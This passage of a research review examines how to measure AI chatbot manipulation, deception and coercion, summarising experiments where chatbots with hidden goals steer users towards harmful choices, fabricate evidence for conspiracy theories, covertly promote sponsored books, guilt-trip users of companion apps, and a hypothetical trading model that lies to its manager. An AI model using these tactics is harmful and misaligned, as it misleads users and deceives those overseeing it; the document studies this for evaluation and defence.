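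The humans had trouble with these cases too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the experts' agreement with the model was 0.15 and their agreement with lay labellers was −0.05. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned something closer to the experts' concept. But 0.15 is very low, so it is weak support for the model's labels on difficult cases. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is wide enough to remain despite a good deal of mislabelling. The rates themselves are less certain because they depend on how the model treats borderline responses.

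The score depends as much on the list of cues as on the judge. The list omits flattery and invented evidence, so the fake clinical trial could score zero.

### Cues and changes of mind

Conversations in which the AI appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change the user's belief, while those in which it maligned an out-group or sowed doubt about the user's surroundings were more likely to. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour.

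It would be a mistake to conclude that frightening people doesn't work. The chatbot chose its tactics as the conversation went along, and it may have turned to fear when somebody was already resisting. Here is an invented example in which fear makes everyone 5 percentage points more likely to change their mind:

| | Change their mind without fear | Change their mind with fear | Share on whom the chatbot uses fear |
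|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easily persuaded people | 60% | 65% | 20% |
| 100 stubborn people | 20% | 25% | 80% |

Of the 100 people who see an appeal to fear, 33 change their minds (13 who are easy to persuade and 20 who are hard to persuade). Of the 100 who don't see one, 52 change their minds. The correlation makes appeals to fear seem to lower persuasion by 19 percentage points, because the chatbot mostly used them on people who were hard to persuade.

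The same problem affects the cues that correlated with more belief change. A participant who already distrusts the government may invite the chatbot to malign it and then readily agree. King writes that certain tactics "may be more likely to result in harmful outcomes", while calling for more research. These correlations give reasons to test particular tactics, but a researcher would have to assign the tactics at random to learn their effects.

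### Differences between countries

Results from India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and US results were more alike, with no significant difference in seven of the twelve comparisons in the paper's table. Indian participants were more likely to sign up and pay in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

These comparisons pool everyone in a country, including people who only read the cards, so they show that outcomes differed between countries but not that the chatbot's effect did. Suppose 30% of Indian participants donate after a chat and 28% after reading cards, while the British figures are 12% and 10%. Indians donate far more often, but the chatbot adds 2 percentage points in both countries. The policies and funds also differed between countries, and the same bonus may be worth more to people in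 one place than in another. Akbulut and colleagues are right that a developer shouldn't assume British results hold in India. But to find out whether Indians are more susceptible to the chatbot, one would have to compare its effect relative to the cards in each country.

### An honest assistant as the comparison

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included a helpful chatbot, which DeepMind's experiments lacked. Each of the 233 participants faced three decisions, either financial ones, such as choosing a product, or emotional ones, such as handling a conflict. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones, for example a product that did not exist or a response that amounted to self-blame.

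Participants talked to one of three assistants. One tried to help them. Another had a secret goal of steering them towards a harmful option. A third had the same kind of goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

| | Helpful assistant | Secret goal | Secret goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
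| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract reports harmful financial choices at 35.8% with the helpful assistant and 62.3% with the one that had a secret goal, but its results section gives different figures. In both sets of figures, the secret goal raised the rate of harmful choices by more than 26 percentage points.

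The experiment comes closer than DeepMind's to measuring outcome harm because the options were harmful by design, although the decisions were hypothetical. It does not isolate the effect of manipulative tactics, because the assistants argued for different options, and one that argued honestly for a bad product would presumably also persuade some people to choose it. Sabour and colleagues measured the effect of an adviser who secretly works against the person taking the advice. On the hidden-influence account, this is manipulation whatever the adviser says.

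The list of strategies barely increased the number of harmful choices. This agrees with the small effect of explicit steering in DeepMind's study, but the experiment had only about 39 people in each combination of assistant and type of decision, too few to be conclusive. Participants' ratings of the options suggest there may be a difference, since the strategies had a larger effect on financial ratings and a smaller one on emotional ratings.

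When the assistant could choose freely from the list, it mostly relied on being pleasant. It used "pleasure induction" in 45.8% of its responses about emotional decisions, compared with 5.1% for guilt. A test for only guilt, fear and pressure would miss much of what this assistant did. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial experiment, 13.2% of participants whose assistant had only the secret goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the strategies. The strategies may therefore have made the manipulation easier to notice.

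### PUPPET and the failure of tactic detectors

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, asked whether detecting manipulative tactics helps to predict changes of belief. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations that 1,035 people in the US and UK had with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants asked for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

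In four of the six conditions, the chatbot had a hidden goal, either harmful or beneficial. A harmful goal might be to make a lonely person depend on the chatbot, and a beneficial one to encourage healthier ways of coping. In the other two conditions, the chatbot was a neutral assistant. Each of the three types was tested with and without personal information about the user. People who talked to a chatbot with a harmful goal had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

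Ratings changed by an average of about 15.8 points, regardless of direction. If one person moves up 15 points and another moves down 15, this average is 15 even though the net change is zero. The figure also includes the neutral conditions. When direction is taken into account, the average change was small, about 0.15 standard deviations.

Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from four earlier research projects. The yes-or-no detectors of manipulation had correlations between −0.02 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change, indistinguishable from zero. Ratings of truthfulness, authenticity and fairness did not predict belief change any better. Only a general rating of persuasiveness predicted it, and only weakly, with a correlation of 0.14.

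This is good evidence that counting tactics is a poor way to estimate how much a conversation changed someone, but weaker evidence that the tactics have no effect. The target ignores the direction of change, so a tactic that persuaded some people and put others off could still appear to have no effect. Random variation in slider ratings also pushes every correlation towards zero.

Language models that predicted the final rating did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual change. Shen and colleagues conclude that the conversation contains information about how much a person's rating will change. But the models were also given each person's starting rating, and someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up. Comparing these results with predictions from the starting rating alone would show how much the conversation added.

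PUPPET's design could help answer the causal question that DeepMind's correlations leave open. At each turn, the software offered each manipulative chatbot three randomly chosen tactics, and the chatbot could use one or none. The chatbot's choice depends on the user, so comparing people by the tactics used can mislead if, for example, fear appeals go mostly to stubborn people. Comparing people by the tactics offered would avoid this problem because the offers were random.

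### Exposing the tactics

If manipulation works because people don't notice it, pointing it out should weaken it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a controlled online experiment. All 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot that was built on the PUPPET design and had a harmful hidden goal. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them began to see labels on manipulative messages. They could click on a labelled message to highlight the manipulative phrase and read an explanation of the tactic and the goal behind it.

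Participants moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without the labels and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

Random assignment makes this a sound estimate of the interface's effect. The 15.3 points are harder to interpret because the experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Smith and colleagues chose statements that had produced large shifts in PUPPET and steered participants towards statements they rated low and felt unsure about. Such ratings tend to rise a little when people are asked again, so some of the change may not have come from manipulation.

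The result fits the hidden-influence account, but general distrust could produce it too. After participants read in the interface that the chatbot could be manipulative, their rating of its good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7, and they thought it less capable. People who hear that an adviser is manipulative may reject its sound advice too, and some participants may have held their ratings steady because they thought that was the purpose of the study. Putting the same labels on an honest chatbot would show how much of the protection comes from suspicion alone.

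The labels were also unrealistically accurate. They came from a plan in which the chatbot named its tactic before writing each reply, and a company that wanted to hide its chatbot's tactics would not supply that plan. Smith and colleagues had tried to detect tactics from the text. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect), while a language model's labels hardly agreed with either person's (0.01 to 0.11). A browser extension that protects people from any chatbot they use would need a far better detector.

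### What a benchmark of tactics can show

Some benchmarks of manipulative tactics use film dialogue, courtroom transcripts or reality television, and others use conversations written by language models. These benchmarks don't measure how people respond, but they can give a developer early warning. If guilt trips appear in 2% of one version's replies and 10% of the next version's replies to the same questions, the developer has good reason to investigate even if no customer has yet changed their mind, because a guilt trip that fails is still process harm.

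That use depends on labels that people can agree on, and the DeepMind and DISARM results show that agreement is difficult outside the obvious cases. It also depends on realistic conversations. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with simulated ones, the share of responses with cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% with only a hidden goal. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. A benchmark built on simulated users may therefore rank two chatbots correctly but badly misestimate how often customers encounter cues such as guilt trips.

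A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The chatbot may be honest, it may use tactics missing from the list, or it may manipulate people in a way that the text alone doesn't reveal. For example, a chatbot that gives financial advice could recommend one fund because its owner earns a commission, and still pass every test of wording if its sentences are polite and accurate. To detect this, an auditor would have to change the commission and see whether the advice changes, or compare customers' choices with those of people whose adviser had no stake in the decision.

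## Deception and the accuracy of what people end up believing

Counting a chatbot's false statements does not measure deception, and neither does counting the false beliefs it leaves people with. A chatbot that recommends a fund for the commission can leave a customer with a false belief without making a false statement. A chatbot can also state a falsehood that nobody believes, or repeat a mistake it has no way to recognize.

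### Lies, errors, omissions and misleading truths

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling someone something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. On this definition, a lie can turn out to be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there, so the lie leaves the guards with a true belief.

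Deception doesn't require a false statement. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a misleading truth a palter.

Many philosophers also hold that deception must be intentional. On that view, a chatbot that repeats an outdated safe dose from a textbook misleads the patient but does not deceive him. Philosophers disagree more about omission. Some count keeping a person from learning something as deception. Others reply that deception requires a false belief, and that not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing it is Riga. Even on this second view, a seller's silence about side effects can deceive a customer who takes it to mean that there are none.

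Traditionally, deceiving someone also means succeeding, but for judging chatbots the wider sense, which includes failed attempts, is more useful.

### Three things to measure

A researcher can check the system's statements, test the person's beliefs, or find out whether the system had contrary information or instructions to mislead. Here is how four invented supplement sellers would come out:

| What the chatbot does | False statement | False belief in the customer | Contrary information or instructions to mislead |
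|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats an outdated safe dose | Yes | Yes | No |
| Invents a clinical trial, and the customer doesn't believe it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says on the first day of sale that no customer has ever complained | No | Yes, that the product has a good record | Yes |
| Invents a trial to support a true warning about drowsiness | Yes | Yes about the trial, no about drowsiness | Yes |

Intention is the hardest part of deception to measure, and some researchers avoid it. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception without it, by whether a system's signals lead people to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) instead requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false.

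The second definition assumes that a researcher can tell what a model considers false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) makes the same distinction between honesty and accuracy. A model is accurate if its beliefs match the facts, and honest if its statements match its beliefs. The paper says that tests of "truthfulness" mostly measure accuracy. But according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a model's beliefs change easily with context, and a model may treat a description of a situation as an invitation to play a role.

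*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a simple example of how a changed answer could be mistaken for a lie. A researcher asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then later asks for the number. Because language models usually pick each next piece of text partly at random, the model may answer 7 in one run and 3 in another, even if the researcher replays an identical conversation up to the last question. Since everything before the answer was the same, the model had not settled on a different number in each run. Neither answer is good evidence of an earlier secret choice, so the change does not show that the model lied about one.

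Shkolnikov also describes a test of whether a falsehood serves a purpose. Suppose a model plays a stock trader and its manager asks whether it traded on inside information. The model could falsely deny a trade it made, which would protect its gains, or falsely confess to a trade it never made, which would gain it nothing. If it favours only the useful falsehood, the advantage of misleading the manager probably contributes to its choice. In Shkolnikov's own experiments on two families of models, some behaviour looked deceptive but did not involve the proposed mechanism. In other tests, the model's preference for a misleading answer depended on what the recipient knew.

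Researchers who run trials with human participants mostly avoid this difficulty by writing the aim into the chatbot's instructions, as in the manipulation experiments. Their results therefore don't show how often a model would deceive people without such instructions.

### A score for accuracy

To find out whether a conversation left someone better informed, a researcher can ask how probable they think a claim is, before and after. Let p be that probability, from 0 to 1, and let t be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Then:

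squared error = (p − t)²

gain in accuracy = (p before − t)² − (p after − t)²

Suppose two customers each go from 50% to 80% confidence in a different claim. A persuasion trial would record a 30-point effect for both. The first claim, that a supplement causes drowsiness, is true, so the first customer's squared error falls by 0.21, from 0.25 to 0.04. The second claim, that a trial has shown the supplement to cure insomnia, is false, so the second customer's squared error rises by 0.39, from 0.25 to 0.64.

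Squaring the distance gives people a reason to state what they really think. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim and states the probability q should expect an error of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is smallest when q is 0.7. With the plain distance, the expected error would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which is smallest when q is 1, so the person would do best by claiming to be certain.

The test needs true claims as well as false ones. Someone who becomes more suspicious, so that their belief in every claim drops from 50% to 30%, gains 0.16 on each false claim and loses 0.24 on each true one. If the researcher asks only about false claims, this person will look better informed. The score also can't be used on questions such as whether the retirement age should rise, which have no truth value t.

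### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In the political trials, the instructions that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, but most of the questions were about policy. Questions about conspiracy theories come closer to having a right answer. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75 could continue. Each then talked with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. People typically sent four or five messages before rating the theory again.

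In the first, second and fourth experiments, the instructions explicitly allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. A model with web search later scored the chatbot's checkable claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted those below 40 as false.

| Experiment and chatbot | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
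| 1: GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3: GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot moved people about equally far in both directions, but the effects on accuracy differed. The automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. For a false theory, moving from 55 to 68.6, the average shift in the first experiment, raises a person's squared error by 0.17, while moving from 55 to 42.9 lowers it by 0.12. These figures describe one typical person. The group's average score would depend on each participant's ratings, and large shifts were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of those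 participants moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those whose chatbot argued for it.

Making more false claims did not clearly make models more persuasive. Of the three models in the fourth experiment that mostly followed the instruction to promote the theory, Claude made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect. The models differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of false claims, but it is consistent with the political experiment, in which more fabrication did not increase persuasion.

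A fourth model, GPT-5.2, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Like the other models, it had its developer's default safety settings, so a capable model can resist such instructions, but this is far from standard.

Participants did not rate the misleading chatbot lower. In the first experiment, those whose chatbot promoted the theory rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 among those whose chatbot argued against it. They also thought it gave them more new information. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after conversations for the theory and by 0.37 after conversations against it. The difference in trust was small, and it was not statistically significant in the second experiment. According to one sentence in the paper, the chatbot that argued against the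 theory got better ratings when the conversations from all four experiments were pooled, but this contradicts the abstract and the separate results. The safest conclusion is that users' ratings don't reveal which chatbot is misleading them.

### What an instruction to be accurate changed

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut how much it raised belief in conspiracy theories by more than half, while it lowered belief about as much as before when arguing against them. Part of the reduction came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model would not argue for the theory. In these conversations it often began to present the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% of the standard model's.

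Costello and colleagues recruited people for the second and third experiments separately rather than randomly assigning them, and the average age was about 59 in the second and 48 in the third. Age might explain some of the difference, although the chatbot was about equally effective against the theories in both groups, which suggests that they responded to it similarly. A single experiment that randomized the accuracy instruction would show whether the instruction caused the difference.

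Even accurate claims moved people towards the theories. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy in each experiment, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. They think the chatbots were paltering, for example by emphasizing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A fact-checker who looks at one claim at a time would miss this, so catching it requires asking what a reader would conclude from the whole conversation.

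When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against conspiracy theories, 11.8% of its claims were false, but it usually moved people closer to the truth about the theory. Participants could still come away with false beliefs about the evidence.

### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Nobody posted anything. Costello and colleagues assumed a participant would share a post if the participant put the likelihood above 50%.

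After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Chatbots arguing for the theory had much less effect. The share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, the share fell by 20.8 points.

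People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, since sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. Whatever the reason, researchers who measured only posts would have concluded that the chatbots barely misled anyone.

### What correction did

After the second rating, everyone whose chatbot had promoted a theory read that the chatbot might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a new chatbot, which had the transcript and the first chatbot's instructions and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points below its starting level.

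This is good evidence that people could abandon a belief that a chatbot had just given them, but weaker evidence about corrections outside a study. Participants rated the theory again immediately, so the experiments don't show whether the old belief returned a week later. The correction also combined a warning that the first chatbot had misled them with a rebuttal of its claims, and either might account for most of the effect. Outside a study, the person correcting a false belief seldom has a transcript and the deceiver's instructions, and may arrive months late. Rebutting false claims would also do little to help someone whom a chatbot had misled with true ones.

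### Advice with a hidden sponsor

In the conspiracy experiments, people knew what the chatbot was arguing for, but a shopping assistant can hide this. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The software randomly chose one in five of the displayed books to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest, and someone picking at random would choose one about 20% of the time.

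Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot built on one of five language models:

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
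| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Using a chatbot instead of a search page made little difference by itself to how often participants chose sponsored books, but instructing the chatbot to promote those books had a large effect. Participants chose them less often when the promotion was hidden, though still at about twice the chance rate.

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and participants who noticed no bias scored zero. In the plain promotion condition, most participants scored zero because they noticed no bias. Among the 22.3% who did notice bias, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

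Salvi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the labels on choices, but that does not prove that labels are useless. A rough calculation from their standard errors puts the effect between 12 percentage points fewer sponsored choices and 1 point more. They also ran the labelled condition a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different recruits. Labels might reduce sponsored choices a little, but they clearly did not bring them near 20%.

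In an earlier experiment, reported in *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and writing a cover letter. Depending on their group, the chatbot's answers contained no advertising, unlabelled advertising, or the same advertising with a "Sponsored" link. Across the groups that saw advertising, 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. About half of those who had the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and no more than four of the 58 clicked on it. Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertising more highly than answers without advertising, but the size of that difference is uncertain because each combination of condition and language model had only about 30 people.

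### Whether true statements can deceive on a sponsor's behalf

Salvi and colleagues' chatbots seldom made up facts. They praised and embellished the sponsored books, and described the others flatly or with caveats. A chatbot could also favor a sponsored book using only true statements. For example, it could tell a shopper that readers love the plot of the sponsored novel and that some find the other one slow, even though both statements would be just as true with the books swapped.

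A chatbot that presents itself as an adviser implies that it chose its remarks to help the shopper find a book she will like. One of Tang and colleagues' participants described this impression: "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." If a sponsor's payment determined the choice, the implication is false, and the shopper is arguably misled rather than only ignorant, even though she has no false belief about either plot and nobody told her that there was no sponsor.

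The reply is convincing when people have reason to think the adviser is impartial, especially when it has been instructed to hide the promotion. True statements can then deceive the shopper about why she is hearing them, even if they give her no false beliefs about the books. The reply is much less convincing for a chatbot that says at the start that it works for the publisher, because the shopper can take its motive into account.

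Learning which books were sponsored also changed some participants' decisions. Participants could keep the book they had chosen or take a dollar instead, and Salvi and colleagues let them decide again after revealing the sponsorship. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each condition where the chatbot promoted books, compared with 1.2 points for the search page. Most participants who had kept their book the first time kept it again. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, but roughly two thirds of participants had preferred the dollar at first, so it seems that few valued their choice highly.

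A more direct test would be to ask shoppers, before revealing anything, how likely it is that someone paid for the recommendation, and compare their answers with those of people who saw the same books without the chatbot's remarks. If there was a sponsor and the conversation made shoppers think payment was less likely, it gave them a false belief or strengthened one. If both groups gave the same answers, the chatbot only left shoppers uninformed. Asking shoppers whether they noticed any bias can't distinguish these cases, because a shopper who trusts the chatbot and one who never wondered about its motives will both say no.

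## Coercion and pressure on a person's options

A deceptive chatbot gives a shopper a false picture of her options, whereas a threat makes the options themselves worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* quotes Joseph Raz as writing that manipulation, "unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options".

### Nozick's six conditions

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 article by Robert Nozick, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies to six conditions. Here they are for a company whose chatbot threatens to delete a customer's health records if he cancels his subscription:

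1. The company aims to keep him from cancelling.
2. It communicates a claim to him.
3. According to the claim, the company will respond to a cancellation in a way that makes cancelling less attractive than staying.
4. He finds the claim credible.
5. He does not cancel.
6. Part of his reason is to make the deletion less likely.

The customer's opinion of the product appears nowhere in the list. He can think the supplement worthless throughout.

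Conditions 5 and 6 mean that a threat is only attempted coercion if the threatened person defies it. Most theorists agree, according to Kiener's entry *Coercion* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Others treat coercion as a technique that someone can use without success. Either way, a study should report how often a system makes threats separately from how often people give in.

Trivial threats, such as a threat to delete a customer's favourite flavours, can also meet Nozick's conditions for coercion. Alan Wertheimer therefore adds that the person must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Serena Olsaretti similarly calls a choice forced if the person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative.

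### The baseline problem

Threats and offers have the same form: "I will do this if, and only if, you do that." To tell them apart, philosophers compare the outcome the person likes less with a baseline, meaning the person's situation without the proposal. If that outcome is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat.

Suppose the chatbot writes, "We keep your records for as long as you subscribe." The customer's less preferred outcome is to cancel and lose the records. If the company normally stores records after people leave, that outcome is worse than the baseline, and the message is a threat. If the company normally deletes records when an account closes, losing them is the baseline, and the message describes an ordinary benefit of subscribing.

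The word "normally" is ambiguous because it can refer to what a person can expect or to what they have a right to. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does as he is told. This is an offer compared with what the slave can expect, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick would use whichever baseline the slave prefers, while Wertheimer asks whether refusing would leave the person worse off than they ought to be.

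The choice of baseline also matters for companies. Suppose the law requires a company to hand over health records on request, but the company has always deleted them instead. If the baseline is its past conduct, keeping the records for subscribers counts as an offer rather than a threat, but only because the company has been breaking the law for years. The moral baseline avoids this result, but people then have to agree on what the company owes its customers. Wertheimer allowed different baselines for different purposes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, so a researcher should state which one a study uses.

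### Measuring a constrained choice

Suppose 1,000 customers click "cancel". A computer randomly assigns half of them to a plain confirmation page and half to a warning that the company will delete their health records if they go ahead. The results are invented:

| Measure | Plain page | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Stay, or leave with the records | Stay, or leave without the records |
| Cost of refusing: smallest payment for which the typical customer would give up what leaving costs | $0 | $200 |
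| Perceived freedom to refuse, 0–100 | 90 | 25 |
| Customers who stay | 10% | 60% |
| Customers who stay once the company promises to keep everyone's records | 10% | 12% |
| Private rating of the supplement, 0–100 | 40 | 40 |

A persuasion trial that compared only the ratings would find no effect, even though the threat raised the share of customers who stayed by 50 percentage points. Almost all of the extra customers leave once the company withdraws the threat, whereas people who had come to like the supplement would have stayed.

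Withdrawing the threat also shows whether people complied because of it. Kiener describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity. The victim would still hand it over if the robber put the gun away.

But a person can comply without being convinced and still not be coerced. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who doubts that a drug is the best course but takes it because the doctor would be upset otherwise. They class this as manipulation because refusing would be awkward for the patient but not unacceptable. Marcia Baron and Allen Wood also discuss manipulation that works by pressure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The private rating therefore helps to distinguish persuasion from pressure, which differs from coercion in how bad it would be to refuse.

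People disagree about how bad the alternatives must be for someone to count as coerced. Olsaretti uses an objective list of needs. Joel Feinberg uses the person's own judgement of how bad the alternatives are, so his account could count someone who is terrified of being patted on the back as coerced by the threat of a pat. A researcher who asks only how free people felt would also count that person as coerced. Researchers who also record how bad the alternatives actually were can see when people felt more or less free than they were.

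### Secrets, jobs and cancellations

Suppose a man tells a chatbot about his affair, and it threatens to tell his wife unless he pays for an upgrade. This is coercion if he believes the threat and pays because he can't accept the consequences. The proposal is a threat under both baselines, because he expected the chatbot to keep the secret and has a right to that. Nozick's conditions require only that he find the threat credible, even if the chatbot has no way to contact his wife. Olsaretti would say that a bluff leaves him free to refuse but still makes his choice involuntary.

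The case is harder if the secret is a crime, because reporting a crime is legitimate. Kiener writes that some philosophers still count such blackmail as coercion because it ties a legitimate act to an unrelated demand. It is also unclear who the coercer is, since almost all theorists assume that coercion comes from people and not from circumstances. Whatever the answer, the man faces the same choice, and the company that runs the chatbot is responsible for removing the threat.

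Philosophers disagree more about the employer's case. A warehouse might, for example, introduce an AI system to set each worker's pace and dismiss anyone who refuses to use it. The new rule is a threat to people who already work there, because dismissal is worse than what they could otherwise expect. For an applicant with no job, the same rule is one of the terms of an offer.

Moralized accounts of coercion make illegitimacy part of the definition. On these accounts, "fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" is not coercive, but a demand for sex under the same threat is. Whether the warehouse case counts as coercion then depends on whether the employer is entitled to set the pace this way. On other accounts, coercion can be justified, as when a police officer tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot.

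Coercion is easier to measure when it is defined only by the lack of an acceptable alternative, because researchers can examine a worker's alternatives without first settling which demands an employer may legitimately make. On this definition, a warehouse that makes the same demand of two workers coerces the one who has rent to pay and no other employer nearby, but only pressures the one who has another good job waiting. The definition does not settle whether the coercion is justified.

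How the worker came to be in a weak position can also matter. David Zimmerman argues that even a job offer is coercive if the employer has actively prevented the person from finding something better. Joan McGregor thinks it can be enough that the worker depends on a much stronger party to avoid serious harm and that party takes advantage of this.

Requiring a 40-minute phone call to cancel a subscription that took two clicks to start is usually pressure short of coercion. If a customer values her time at $20 an hour, the call costs her about $13, less than one month of a $15 subscription. The obstacle is unfair and will keep some people paying, but most can get past it. A phone-only rule would be a more serious obstacle for a deaf customer. If the company offered no working way to cancel and kept charging someone who needed the money for food, she would have no acceptable way out, and even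 people who reserve "coercion" for explicit threats would have reason to object.

### A companion that says it will suffer

AI companions are chatbots that companies market as friends, partners or sources of emotional support. When a companion begs a user to stay by saying it will suffer if they leave, it pressures the user without removing any option. The user can still close the app and lose nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stipulates that its discussion of coercion excludes emotional manipulation. Its entry on manipulation lists a threat to sulk or withdraw friendship as "emotional blackmail".

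Stephen White gives the strongest reason to treat the companion's plea as more than ordinary pressure. He argues that someone who threatens to harm themselves unfairly burdens another person with responsibility for preventing it, even if the act would not otherwise wrong that person. A user who sincerely believes that the companion will suffer may feel this burden heavily, but a user who doesn't believe it loses almost nothing by leaving.

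*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how companion apps respond to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's reply.

Replies were manipulative in 59% of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, gave no manipulative replies. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% leaves out Flourish. With Flourish included, the figure is about 31% (374 of 1,200 replies).

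The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About 50 replies (13% of the manipulative replies, but only 5% of all replies on the five apps that used manipulation) used what De Freitas and colleagues call "physical or coercive restraint", such as a character grabbing the user's arm. The label can mislead, because the restraint is only described in text and the user can still leave. The audit also doesn't show whether the companies designed these replies or the models learned them in training.

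The researchers then tested such replies in an experiment with 1,161 American adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The software then told them their required time was over and had them send a goodbye. Jessie gave one of six randomly assigned replies, and participants could stay for up to ten more minutes or click a prominent "End Conversation" button.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Further seconds, on average |
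|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day (control) | 0.23 | 16 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

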